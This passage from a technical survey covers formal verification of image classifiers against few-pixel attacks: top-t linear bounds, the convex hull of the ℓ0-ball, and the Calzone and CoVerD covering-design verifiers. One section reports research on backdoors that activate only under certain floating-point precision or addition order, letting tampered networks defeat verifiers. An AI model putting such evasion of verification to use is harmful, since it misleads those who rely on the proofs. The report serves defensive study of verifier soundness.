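VHAGaR finds further dependencies by solving small optimisation problems about pairs of neurons. It also runs an attack before the main search, which provides a good first solution and suggested values for some of the 0/1 variables. With both the dependencies and the attack, it was 78.6 times faster than the plain mixed-integer program, but that figure does not separate their effects. On a 540-neuron convolutional network, with a blackened area as the perturbation, the plain program still had a large gap between its bounds after ten minutes. Adding the dependencies narrowed the gap faster, and with the attack as well, VHAGaR reached the exact answer in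 72 seconds.

VHAGaR covers ℓ∞ perturbations and six changes to visible features, including blackened areas, but not changes to any t pixels. The equalities in the example hold because the position of the changed pixel is known. In an ℓ0-ball, the attacker may choose any pixel, so no neuron that depends on the image is certain to keep its value. Once a verifier has chosen the pixels, the unaffected neurons become constants, as in the convolutional network above. Ordinary neuron ranges already capture this, because the original image is known and the encoding doesn't need a second copy of the network with its own variables.

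*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reuses work between images by verifying the ε-balls of several inputs together when the network computes similar values on them. This method also addresses ε-balls, not arbitrary sets of t pixels.

### Solver tolerances and floating-point arithmetic

The encoding is exact for real numbers, but solvers round numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver treats a = 0.00001 as zero and the upper bound on a neuron is u = 10,000. The constraint r ≤ u·a then allows the neuron to output 0.1 when it should output 0. With u = 1, the error would be at most 0.00001. Tighter bounds therefore make the result more reliable as well as faster to compute.

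Numerical errors can lead to false proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested several verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues built in 2021 to trigger numerical errors in verifiers. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, failed to detect the network's hidden behaviour, but the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, which use bound propagation and branching instead of a mixed-integer solver, detected it.

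Running the network on the image is enough to detect a false counterexample, but there is no equally simple check for a false proof. Requiring the minimum margin to be slightly above zero can compensate for small errors, but choosing that threshold requires a bound on their size.

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can be wrong about the network in use, because that network rounds its results, and the order of additions can then change the outcome. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1.

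Szász and colleagues used this to attack verifiers. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that detects the precision or order of the calculations, and connected that neuron to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that changes the predictions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it classified ten images together and 0.11% accurate when it classified one at a time.

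They then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, including MIPVerify and several versions of β-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three backdoors that depended on the order of additions. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, although some valid orders of addition would trigger it.

The experiment shows that even small rounding errors can invalidate a proof if someone has tampered with the weights, since a tiny numerical difference can switch on entirely different behaviour. It does not show how often proofs fail for ordinary networks, because the networks it used were built to defeat verification. Szász and colleagues prove their theoretical results for single fixed inputs, so a proof for an ℓ0-ball has the same weakness as a proof for an ℓ∞-ball. They expect that sound verification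 of a deployed network will require strong assumptions about its environment. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rules are all fixed and known, bound propagation can follow the same steps and give a valid guarantee for that environment.

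## Linear bounds over all few-pixel changes

The smallest box containing an ℓ0-ball contains every possible image, so it gives very wide neuron ranges. Linear bound propagation can avoid this box because it only requires the minimum and maximum of linear functions over the input set, and a short calculation gives both exactly for an ℓ0-ball.

### The top-t bound

Suppose that pixel i of a greyscale image lies between a_i and b_i, and take a linear function g(y) = w₁y₁ + … + w_v·y_v. Its value can be split into the value at the original image x and one contribution per pixel:

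g(y) = g(x) + w₁(y₁ − x₁) + … + w_v(y_v − x_v)

An unchanged pixel contributes zero. A changed pixel lowers g most when it moves to one end of its range, so its lowest possible contribution is

d_i = min( w_i(a_i − x_i), w_i(b_i − x_i) )

This number is never positive. Since the attacker can change at most t pixels, at most t contributions differ from zero. The minimum over the ℓ0-ball is therefore

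min over y ∈ B_t(x) of g(y) = g(x) + the sum of the t lowest d_i

The bound is exact because an actual image reaches it. In this image, the t pixels with the lowest contributions are at the ends of their ranges and all other pixels keep their original values. The maximum of g is g(x) plus the t highest contributions.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the top-t bound. For a 28 × 28 image and t = 5, it accounts for all 2.4 × 10¹² pixel sets by computing 784 contributions and adding five of them. The running time grows linearly with the number of pixels.

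Their example is the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ with pixel values in [−1, 1] and t = 2. The function equals 3.95 at the image (−0.3, 0, 0.65).

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Value that lowers the function most | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | −1 | −11.55 |

Over the box, all three pixels can change, and the minimum is 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12. With t = 2, only the two lowest contributions count, so the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6, reached at the image (−0.3, 1, −1).

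This small difference determines whether the proof succeeds in their example, which aims to show that a small network's output is never negative. The function is the input of one hidden neuron in that network. Box ranges give a lower bound of −1 on the output, while top-t ranges give 0.05.

### Colour pixels

For a colour image, a pixel's contribution is the sum of its channels' contributions, because the attacker can change each channel separately. Suppose a pixel has the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and its channels have the weights 1, −2 and 0.5. The channels' lowest contributions are −0.2, −1 and −0.45, so the attacker can lower the function by 1.65 by changing the pixel to pure green, (0, 1, 0). The verifier computes this total for every pixel and adds the t lowest totals. Deng and colleagues prove that the result is exact.

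The verifier has to add up each pixel's channel values before it selects the t lowest sums. If it selected single channel values, it would allow a drop of only 1 for this pixel at t = 1, and might certify a non-robust image. Allowing 3t channel values would restore soundness but loosen the bound, because these values could come from 3t different pixels. Suppose three pixels each have one channel that contributes −1 and two that contribute nothing. An attacker who changes one pixel can lower the function by 1, but the looser bound allows a drop of 3.

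### Earlier versions and auto_LiRPA

Chiang and colleagues had already proposed the idea in 2020 in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, as had Xu and colleagues in their work on general input sets, which comes with the software library auto_LiRPA. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, both versions assume single-channel images with values in [0, 1]. Their own version works for any ranges and any number of channels. They also use it when the attacker may change only pixels from a chosen subset.

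The ranges matter because many networks take standardised inputs, computed by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the pixel range [0, 1] becomes [−2, 2]. A pixel with the standardised value 0.5 and weight 1 can then lower a function by 2.5, but a formula for the range [0, 1] allows a drop of only 0.5. The resulting lower bound can be too high, which can lead to a false proof.

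Deng and colleagues found this problem in auto_LiRPA. Its ℓ0 code assumes values in [0, 1] regardless of the input bounds the user supplies. It reported "Verified" for some images with known counterexamples, so they left it out of their comparison of verifiers. They stress that the error is in the code and that the method is sound. The code also counts channel values instead of whole pixels.

### From one linear function to a whole network

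The program verifies a network by using the top-t bound for the margins and for the neuron ranges that determine the ReLU lines at every earlier layer. These ranges are exact in the first layer because each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the pixels. Deng and colleagues prove by induction that the procedure is sound. If the ranges of all earlier layers hold for every image in the ball, the lines drawn from them are valid, and so are the ranges of the next layer.

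Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the bound to GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that runs on a graphics processor and propagates linear bounds over boxes. GPUPoly divides the pixels among many threads, which add up the pixels' contributions and merge the sums in pairs. In the new version, each thread also keeps a list of its t lowest contributions, and each merge selects the t lowest from the two lists combined. The work per merge grows with t, but the total running time stayed similar.

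To save memory, they pass these contributions between threads as 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, which can require rounding. If a program rounds −11.55 to a slightly higher number, the lower bound can end up above the true minimum, so a sound program has to round down.

### The convex hull of the ℓ0-ball

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, because its value at a weighted average of points can't be lower than its lowest value at those points. The top-t bound is therefore exact for the hull as well, and a linear bound can't exclude the additional images in the hull.

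Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull with a scaled distance for each pixel:

- δ_i(y) = (y_i − x_i)/(b_i − x_i) if y_i > x_i
- δ_i(y) = (x_i − y_i)/(x_i − a_i) if y_i < x_i
- δ_i(y) = 0 if y_i = x_i

The distance is the fraction of the way the pixel has moved towards the end of its range. In the range [−1, 1], a move from 0.7 down to 0.3 has distance 0.4/1.7, or about 0.24. A move from 0.7 up to 1 is shorter but has distance 1, because it reaches the end of the range. If a pixel starts at one end, any move beyond that end has infinite distance.

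They prove that the convex hull of the ℓ0-ball consists of all images that satisfy two conditions:

- every pixel lies in its range
- δ₁(y) + … + δ_v(y) ≤ t

The hull is the intersection of the box, described by the first condition, and a polytope, described by the second. The polytope resembles an ℓ1-ball, which limits the total change over all pixels. If every pixel starts in the middle of the range [−1, 1], the polytope is exactly the ℓ1-ball of radius t. Otherwise, it extends further in some directions than in others.

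For a 28 × 28 image and t = 5, the hull contains images in which 50 pixels have each moved 10% of the way to the end of their range, and images in which all 784 pixels have each moved 0.6% of the way.

One half of the proof shows that the set defined by the two conditions contains the hull. An image in the ℓ0-ball has at most t nonzero distances, each at most 1, so their sum is at most t. The set therefore contains the ball and, because it is convex, the ball's hull.

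The other half of the proof shows that the set contains no points outside the hull. By the Krein–Milman theorem, a closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its extreme points, which are the points that don't lie midway between two other points of the set. It is therefore enough to show that every extreme point is in the ℓ0-ball.

Take a point of the set with a pixel whose distance is strictly between 0 and 1. There are two cases:

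- **The distances add up to less than t.** The pixel can move slightly in either direction without leaving the set. The original point lies midway between the two results, so it is not extreme.
- **The distances add up to exactly t.** Because t is a whole number, at least one other pixel also has a fractional distance. One of the two can move slightly further from its original value while the other moves back by the same scaled distance, or the reverse. The sum remains t, so the point again lies midway between two others.

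For example, with a black image of two pixels and t = 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) lies midway between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). An extreme point can therefore only have distances of 0 or 1. Since these add up to at most t, it changes at most t pixels.

The argument would fail if the limit were not a whole number. With a limit of 1.5, the point (1, 0.5) would be extreme even though it changes two pixels.

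For colour images, the largest distance among a pixel's channels replaces δ_i(y). Once one channel has moved halfway, the other two can also move halfway without using more of the budget. The proof must also show that, at an extreme point, all non-zero distances within a pixel are equal. If one were smaller than the largest, its channel could move either way without affecting the largest. The proof then moves the channels with non-zero distances together.

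### The same hull in the mixed-integer program

The relaxed mixed-integer program from the previous section leads to the same hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's paper does not include this result, but a short derivation proves it. For pixel values in [0, 1], the constraints are

x_i·(1 − z_i) ≤ y_i ≤ x_i + (1 − x_i)·z_i and z₁ + … + z_v ≤ t

Now let each z_i take any value from 0 to 1. If y_i is above x_i, the right-hand inequality requires z_i ≥ (y_i − x_i)/(1 − x_i). If y_i is below x_i, the left-hand inequality requires z_i ≥ (x_i − y_i)/x_i. In both cases, the smallest permitted z_i is δ_i(y). Suitable values of z₁, …, z_v therefore exist if and only if each δ_i(y) is at most 1 and the δ_i(y) sum to at most t, which are the conditions for the hull. For a colour pixel, all three channels share one z_i, which must be at least the largest channel distance.

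The solver's first linear program thus represents the pixel changes as tightly as any convex set can. With the same neuron ranges, its minimum is at least as high as the top-t bound on the margin. The linear program keeps both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h for an undecided ReLU, while bound propagation must use a single lower line. However, solving a linear program takes longer than adding t contributions.

### Why similar volumes give different bounds

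The ℓ1-like polytope is simpler than the hull, and in high dimensions it has almost the same volume. For k pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive the formulas

volume of the polytope = volume of the box · t^k/k!

volume of the hull = volume of the polytope · Σ (−1)^r · (k choose r) · (1 − r/t)^k

where the sum runs from r = 0 to t − 1. The volume of the hull divided by that of the box also has a simple interpretation. It is the probability that k random numbers, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], add up to at most t. Neither volume depends on the original image.

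For t = 2, the formulas give:

| Pixels | Polytope volume in excess of the hull | Box volume divided by hull volume |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 3,600 |
| 20 | 0.002% | 2.3 × 10¹² |

The minimum of a linear function over a set depends on how far the set extends in one direction, and a long, thin spike can extend far while adding very little volume. The polytope has such spikes, even though these volumes suggest that it is a good substitute for the hull and the box a terrible one. A single pixel can use up the whole budget by moving t times as far as its range allows, so the minimum over the polytope is g(x) plus t times the single lowest contribution.

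In the three-pixel example, this gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. Reaching this value would require the third pixel to be −2.65, but its lowest allowed value is −1. The table compares the resulting neuron ranges and the largest error of the upper ReLU line for each range.

| Input set | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest error of the upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 | 12 | 6.00 |
| ℓ1-like polytope | −19.15 | 9.95 | 6.55 |
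| ℓ0-ball or its hull | −10.6 | 9.55 | 5.02 |

Whether the box or the polytope gives a better bound depends on how the contributions are distributed. Suppose there are 100 pixels and t = 5. If one pixel contributes −1 and each of the others −0.01, the top-t bound lowers the function by 1.04, the box by 1.99 and the polytope by 5. If every pixel contributes −0.1, the top-t bound and the polytope both lower it by 0.5 and the box lowers it by 10. The top-t bound is never worse than either. For t = 1, the polytope and the hull are identical, because no distance can exceed 1 if the distances sum to at most 1.

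Earlier work on verifying text classifiers dealt with a similar set, in which the attacker replaces up to t words and each word, represented as a list of numbers, corresponds to a colour pixel. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang and colleagues (2019) enclosed the hull in a simplex, a generalisation of a triangle to higher dimensions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that Huang and colleagues considered it infeasible to work with the hull itself. A 2021 method by Behl and colleagues gives tight bounds over a simplex and could handle the ℓ1-like polytope exactly, but it does not support the polytope's intersection with a box.

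The top-t bound also applies to text if each word has a box that encloses the numbers representing it and its possible replacements. Such a box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so the bound remains sound but is no longer exact.

### Where the remaining error comes from

The top-t bound is exact for linear functions, but a network's margin is not linear. Take the margin 1 − 3y₁ + 3·ReLU(y₁ − y₂) from the previous section, with a black image and t = 1. The margin is at least 1 throughout the ℓ0-ball. The input of the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so its lower line is α(y₁ − y₂). The best slope is α = 1/2, which gives the bound 1 − 1.5y₁ − 1.5y₂. The exact minimum of this bound over the ball is −0.5, so the proof fails.

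No other line would help, because the hull contains the point (0.5, 0.5), where the true margin is −0.5. The same limit applies to any ReLU network. The first layer's weighted sums have the same ranges over the hull as over the ball, so the ReLU lines are valid for the entire hull, and the same holds at each later layer. A single top-t check can therefore succeed only if the prediction is the same throughout the hull, including for small changes spread over many pixels. auto_LiRPA can search for better slopes by gradient ascent, but it can't overcome this limit because it still bounds the whole ball as one problem.

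A proof can also fail when the hull contains no counterexample, because the errors of many ReLUs add up. Suppose an image has ten mid-grey pixels with the value 0.5, t = 1, and the margin is

1 − 0.2·(ReLU(2y₁ − 1) + … + ReLU(2y₁₀ − 1))

The most damaging one-pixel change turns a pixel white and lowers the margin from 1 to 0.8. But since the attacker may choose any pixel, the input of every ReLU has the range [−1, 1]. The upper line for each ReLU is then y_i, which is 0.5 too high at the original image. The margin's lower bound becomes 1 − 0.2·(y₁ + … + y₁₀), which is 0 at the original image and −0.1 when one pixel turns white. The bound is this low because it adds up the errors of all ten ReLUs, even though the attacker can affect only one of them.

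The errors shrink when fewer pixels are open to change. With k open pixels, the other ReLUs keep their original output of zero, and the top-t bound is 0.9 − 0.1k, which is positive for k up to eight. A box over the same k pixels gives a bound of 1 − 0.2k, which is positive only for k up to four.

The bounds are especially loose for convolutional networks. One pixel affects only a small part of their first layer, but when any pixel may change, the range of every neuron has to allow for a change. Limiting the number of changed pixels also narrows each range less than in a fully connected network. A neuron with a 4 × 4 filter depends on 16 pixels. If all of them contribute equally, changing five has 31% of the effect of changing them all. For a fully connected neuron with 784 inputs, the figure is 0.6%. Deng and colleagues also name the sparse weights of convolutional networks as a reason why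 limiting the number of changed pixels gives looser bounds on them.

### One changed pixel anywhere in the image

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how often a single top-t check is enough when t = 1 and every pixel is open. For each of eight networks, they ran the extended GPUPoly on every correctly classified image among the first 100 test images. They compared the results with those of Calzone, an earlier complete verifier for ℓ0-balls. The neuron counts in the table come from Deng and colleagues, who used the same networks. "PGD" marks networks trained on images from a gradient-based attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both in greyscale.

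| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Robust images | Proved by top-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD, fully connected | 1,000 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 3,604 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 3,604 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 4,504 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 3,604 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 4,504 | 83 | 0 |
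| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall PGD | 4,852 | 61 | 0 |

The top-t bound proved 230 of the 692 robust cases, or 33%. It succeeded on almost every image for the fully connected network and on none for the largest network. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the Fashion-MNIST networks have as many neurons as their MNIST counterparts but different success rates. Training seems to matter too, since the two ConvSmall networks for MNIST have the same number of neurons but also differ in success rate. According to Deng and colleagues, training specifically against ℓ0 attacks generally makes networks easier to verify, but none of the eight networks was trained this way.

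These failures occurred at t = 1, the smallest possible budget. In that case, a verifier can instead check the pixels one at a time. For larger t, it can still limit each check to a subset of the pixels.

### Random subsets of up to 200 pixels

In a second experiment, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed changes only within a set of k pixels, with k up to 200. They used three networks with one image each. For each k, they drew 500 random sets and tried to prove that changing at most t pixels in a set could not alter the prediction. They repeated this for t = 1 to 6 with the top-t bound, the box and the ℓ1-like polytope.

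The top-t bound succeeded at least as often as the box in every setting. Its advantage was greatest for small t and large k, where the box contains many images that exceed the budget. When k = t, the two methods check the same set. The top-t bound also succeeded much more often than the polytope for every t above 1. For t = 5 and 6, even the box did better than the polytope, although the box has a far larger volume.

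Three images are too few to predict success rates for other images or networks. However, the top-t bound is mathematically guaranteed to give ranges at least as narrow as the other two. Its average running time was close to that of the box method and sometimes lower. The top-t bound also speeds up CoVerD, a complete verifier that covers the ℓ0-ball by checking sets of pixels, because CoVerD can verify larger sets in one check and therefore needs fewer checks.

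## Covering many pixel sets with one check

A check with linear bounds is more likely to succeed when only a few pixels can change, but proving one small set of pixels safe does not rule out attacks on other sets. A verifier can combine such checks to prove the image safe against changes to any t pixels if every set of t pixels lies inside at least one set it has proved safe.

In *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) built the verifier Calzone on this idea. To their knowledge, it was the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks.

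### From k pixels to every t of them

Suppose a verifier has proved that the prediction is the same throughout the box neighbourhood of k pixels. An attacker who changes only t of these pixels produces an image in the same box, because the other k − t pixels can keep their original values. The proof therefore covers every set of t pixels chosen from the k. One successful check of 50 pixels covers all 1,225 pairs and all 2,118,760 sets of five.

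The converse is false. Take the ten-pixel image from the previous section, in which every pixel has the value 0.5 and the margin is

1 − 0.2·(ReLU(2y₁ − 1) + … + ReLU(2y₁₀ − 1))

For t = 2, the worst attack turns two pixels white and lowers the margin to 0.6, so the prediction is robust. But the box over any six pixels also contains the image in which all six are white, where the margin is −0.2. Even a complete verifier would therefore reject this box, although none of the 15 pixel pairs it covers can change the prediction.

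A failed check doesn't show that changing t of the pixels can alter the label. Altering it may require changing more than t of them, or the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier has to check smaller sets.

In the example, the box over any four pixels passes with a bound of 0.2. For t = 2, a verifier can therefore divide the ten pixels into five groups of two and check the union of every two groups, which takes ten checks of four pixels each. Any two pixels, whether in the same group or different groups, lie in at least one of these unions, so the ten checks cover all 45 pairs of pixels. A single top-t check of all ten pixels fails, with a bound of −0.2.

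### Covering designs

The ten unions form a covering design. In general, a covering design C(v, k, t) is a collection of k-element subsets of v pixels, called blocks, such that every t pixels lie together in at least one block. Deng and colleagues give a smaller example, with the four pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, blocks of three pixels and t = 2:

{1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8}, {3, 7, 8}

The first block contains the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 7} and {3, 7}. The second adds {1, 8} and {3, 8}, and the third adds {7, 8}, which completes the six pairs. Some pairs occur twice, which the definition allows.

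The grouping method from the ten-pixel example also works for full-size images. For t = 2 and blocks of at most 50 pixels, a 28 × 28 image needs 32 groups of at most 25 pixels. There are 496 ways to choose two of these groups, so 496 checks can replace the 306,936 needed to check each pair of pixels separately.

The Schönheim bound gives a minimum for the number of blocks in any covering. For t = 2, its proof counts how often each pixel must occur:

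1. Fix one of the 784 pixels. It must share a block with each of the other 783.
2. A block of 50 that contains this pixel has room for 49 others. Since 783/49 is about 15.98, the pixel must occur in at least 16 blocks.
3. The same is true of every pixel, so the blocks have at least 784 × 16 = 12,544 places in total.
4. Each block has 50 places, and 12,544/50 = 250.88, so there must be at least 251 blocks.

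For larger t, the argument repeats. If one removes a fixed pixel from all the blocks that contain it, what remains must cover every set of t − 1 other pixels. This gives the general formula, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number:

number of blocks ≥ ⌈ v/k · ⌈ (v − 1)/(k − 1) · … · ⌈ (v − t + 1)/(k − t + 1) ⌉ … ⌉ ⌉

For the four-pixel example, the bound is ⌈4/3 · ⌈3/2⌉⌉ = 3, so every covering needs at least three blocks. In other cases, the smallest covering may be larger than the bound.

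For a 28 × 28 image, the minimum numbers of blocks are:

| t | Sets of t pixels | Blocks of 20 | Blocks of 50 | Blocks of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 1,647 | 251 | 64 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 71,109 | 4,265 | 571 |
| 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 million | 69,416 | 4,625 |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10¹² | 158 million | 1.16 million | 37,775 |

For t = 5, blocks of 50 pixels could reduce the number of checks by a factor of up to two million. When k = 50, the number of blocks still grows by a factor of about 16 each time t increases by one.

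### How Calzone verifies an image

Calzone first plans a decreasing sequence of block sizes. It then verifies the image as follows:

1. It covers all v pixels with blocks of the first size, k₁.
2. It gives the box neighbourhood of each block to GPUPoly, without the later top-t extension. If GPUPoly proves the block robust, Calzone needs no further checks inside it.
3. If the check fails, Calzone refines the block, which means that it covers the block's pixels with smaller blocks and checks those in the same way.
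4. If a block of exactly t pixels fails, Calzone passes it to an exact mixed-integer solver.
5. If the solver finds a counterexample, the image is not robust and the search ends. If no unproved blocks remain, the image is robust.

When Calzone refines a failed block, it only has to cover the t-pixel sets inside that block. For example, when t = 2, a failed block of 50 pixels contains 1,225 pairs to cover.

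The soundness proof shows that, after the first covering, every t-pixel set lies in a block that is either proved robust or still to be checked. When GPUPoly proves a block robust, the proof applies to every t-pixel set inside it. When a check fails, smaller blocks replace the block, and each of its t-pixel sets lies in at least one of them. Once no blocks remain to be checked, the proved boxes together contain the whole ℓ0-ball. This conclusion holds as long as GPUPoly and the mixed-integer solver are sound.

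Calzone is also complete, given an exact solver. Each refinement produces strictly smaller blocks, so the process must end. If the image is not robust, some counterexample changes at most t pixels, and these lie in a set T of exactly t pixels. A sound check fails for every block that contains T, so unless Calzone finds another counterexample first, it keeps refining until it reaches T, where the solver finds the attack. Any counterexample from the solver changes at most t pixels, because its block has only t.

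The order of the checks doesn't affect correctness, but it can affect how quickly the program finds an attack. A program that refines each failed block immediately may reach a dangerous set of t pixels early, while one that finishes the whole first covering before refining anything may have to check many safe blocks first. For a robust image, the order doesn't change the total number of checks, because every branch has to end in a proof.

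### The trade-off in block size

Large blocks require fewer checks than small ones, but those checks fail more often. To see how much block size can matter, consider a made-up example with a 28 × 28 image, t = 2, and coverings built from pairs of groups as before. Suppose that checks fail for 60% of the blocks with 98 pixels, 3% of those with 28, 0.5% of those with 14 and 0.2% of those with 8.

| Sequence of block sizes | Checks in the first covering | Later checks | Total |
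|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 0 | 306,936 |
| 98, 2 | 120 | 342,216 | 342,336 |
| 28, 2 | 1,540 | 17,464 | 19,004 |
| 14, 2 | 6,216 | 2,828 | 9,044 |
| 8, 2 | 19,110 | 1,070 | 20,180 |
| 28, 14, 2 | 1,540 | 4,481 | 6,021 |
| 98, 28, 14, 2 | 120 | 8,845 | 8,965 |

Starting with blocks of 98 and then going directly to pairs takes more checks than testing every pair from the start. The 120 blocks overlap, so many pairs appear in more than one of the 72 that fail. Going from blocks of 28 to blocks of 14 to pairs takes the fewest checks of any sequence in the table. The first step clears most of the image with few checks, and the second avoids splitting a failed block of 28 into all its 378 pairs. Adding a larger first block increases the total.

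The best sequence depends on the network and the image. If a network's prediction is stable when 98 pixels vary freely, 120 checks might be enough. If the prediction often changes when 14 pixels vary freely, Calzone has to use smaller blocks.

### How the planner chooses the sizes

According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, before Calzone starts, it estimates the share of blocks that pass and the average time per check for each block size. It does this by drawing 400 random sets of pixels of each size and checking them with GPUPoly. For t = 2 and all sizes from 2 to 99, the sampling takes 39,200 checks, or about 39 seconds at a millisecond each.

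Calzone then uses dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and reuses their answers in larger ones. According to Deng and colleagues, it fixes a refinement size in advance for each block size so as to minimise the expected verification time. A recurrence for this calculation uses the following quantities:

- p_k is the share of k-pixel blocks that pass, and s_k is the average time to check one
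- N(k, k′) is the number of blocks of size k′ in the covering of k pixels
- F(k) is the expected time still needed after a block of k pixels has failed

The calculation starts with F(t), the average time of the mixed-integer solver on a failed block of t pixels. For every larger k,

F(k) = min over t ≤ k′ < k of N(k, k′) · ( s_k′ + q(k′, k) · F(k′) )

where q(k′, k) is the probability that a block of size k′ fails, given that it lies inside a failed block of size k. The term in brackets is the expected cost of one smaller block. Calzone always has to check it, and with probability q(k′, k) also has to refine it or pass it to the solver. The program works upwards from t, and for each k stores the k′ that gives the minimum. The last step treats the whole image as a failed block of v pixels, and the best k′ there is the size for the first covering.

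The probability q(k′, k) is higher than the overall failure rate, 1 − p_k′, because a failed block is more likely to contain difficult pixels. If every subset of a passing block would also pass, all failures at size k′ occur inside failed blocks of size k, which gives

q(k′, k) = (1 − p_k′)/(1 − p_k)

In the made-up example, 3% of the blocks of 28 fail and 0.5% of the blocks of 14 fail. A block of 14 inside a failed block of 28 therefore fails with probability 0.5/3, or about 17%. A planner that used 0.5% instead would estimate about 1,900 checks for the sequence 28, 14, 2, which actually takes about 6,000. The 17% figure assumes that a block fails whenever one of its subsets fails. This holds for a complete verifier but is only approximately true for linear bounds, because a program may choose different ReLU lines for the smaller box.

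A sample of 400 can also miss rare failures. If 0.5% of blocks fail, the sample has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The planner would then estimate that no blocks of this size need refinement. In a covering with a million blocks, about 5,000 would fail, and the estimate would omit the cost of refining them. Bad estimates make Calzone slower, but they can't cause a false proof, because the soundness argument doesn't depend on them.

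The refinement size depends only on the size of the failed block, so Calzone treats a block over the strokes of a digit the same as one over the empty background, although the strokes may need much smaller blocks. A planner that accounted for pixel position could avoid some failed checks, but it would need separate estimates for different parts of the image.

### Results and limits

Shapira and colleagues tested Calzone on several datasets and networks for t up to 5. It typically finished within a few minutes, but the hardest cases, such as those at t = 5, took a few hours. They compared it with a mixed-integer program, which did not scale even to t = 3.

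That comparison probably depends on the type of network, since convolutional networks were the only type on which the whole-ball program that Deng and colleagues later tested failed in every case. Coverings therefore aren't always necessary for t = 3, although they seem much more important for those networks.

Calzone's running times rise steeply at t = 5. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, which shares two authors with the Calzone paper, reports that Calzone often reached a five-hour time limit at this value. It also reports that Calzone takes its coverings from a stored database and limits them to blocks of at most 99 pixels and at most 10⁷ blocks per covering. The coverings are 4.04 times as large as the Schönheim bound for t = 4 and 8.44 times as large for t = 5.

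At t = 5, a set of five pixels therefore lies in more than eight blocks on average, although one successful check would be enough. This repetition is especially wasteful when blocks fail, because Calzone may then refine several blocks that contain the same difficult pixels.

If these ratios applied to every block size, the first covering of a 28 × 28 image would have the following sizes:

| t | Block size | Blocks | Time at a millisecond per check |
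|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 19,000 | 19 seconds |
| 4 | 50 | 280,000 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 99 | 319,000 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 50 | 9.8 million | 2.7 hours |

For t = 5, blocks of 50 would come close to the limit of 10⁷. If a network needs smaller blocks, Calzone would have to start with larger ones that mostly fail and then refine them. Even if every block of 50 passed, checking the first covering would take more than half of the five hours. The time per check varies with the network and the hardware, but the increase from t = 4 to t = 5 would still be about 35-fold.

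A 32 × 32 image has about 3.8 times as many five-pixel sets as a 28 × 28 image, so covering them takes roughly 3.8 times as many blocks of the same size. Colour doesn't increase the number of blocks, but the three free channel values per pixel make the checks harder to pass.

According to Deng and colleagues, a more basic limit is that Calzone works well only when GPUPoly can verify large blocks, because every check has to include all the changed pixels in one block. Finite geometry provides some smaller coverings, closer to the Schönheim bound, which reduce the number of checks but don't make a block of a given size easier to verify.

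## Smaller coverings from projective geometry

Calzone's running time depends mostly on its first covering. This covering spans the whole image, with 784 or 1,024 pixels, while a refinement spans only one failed block, typically of 80 pixels or fewer. Each extra block in the first covering can also fail and need refinement. Since Calzone's coverings for t = 5 are more than eight times as large as the Schönheim bound, a smaller first covering could save a lot of time.

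*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* introduced CoVerD, which checks and refines blocks as Calzone does but takes its first covering from projective geometry. In projective spaces with finitely many points, the lines and planes form very small coverings.

### The Fano plane and larger spaces

The smallest example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines of three points each:

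{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 7}, {1, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 7}

Every two points lie on exactly one line, so the seven lines form a covering design C(7, 3, 2). Each line covers three of the 21 pairs of points, so no covering with blocks of three can have fewer than seven blocks.

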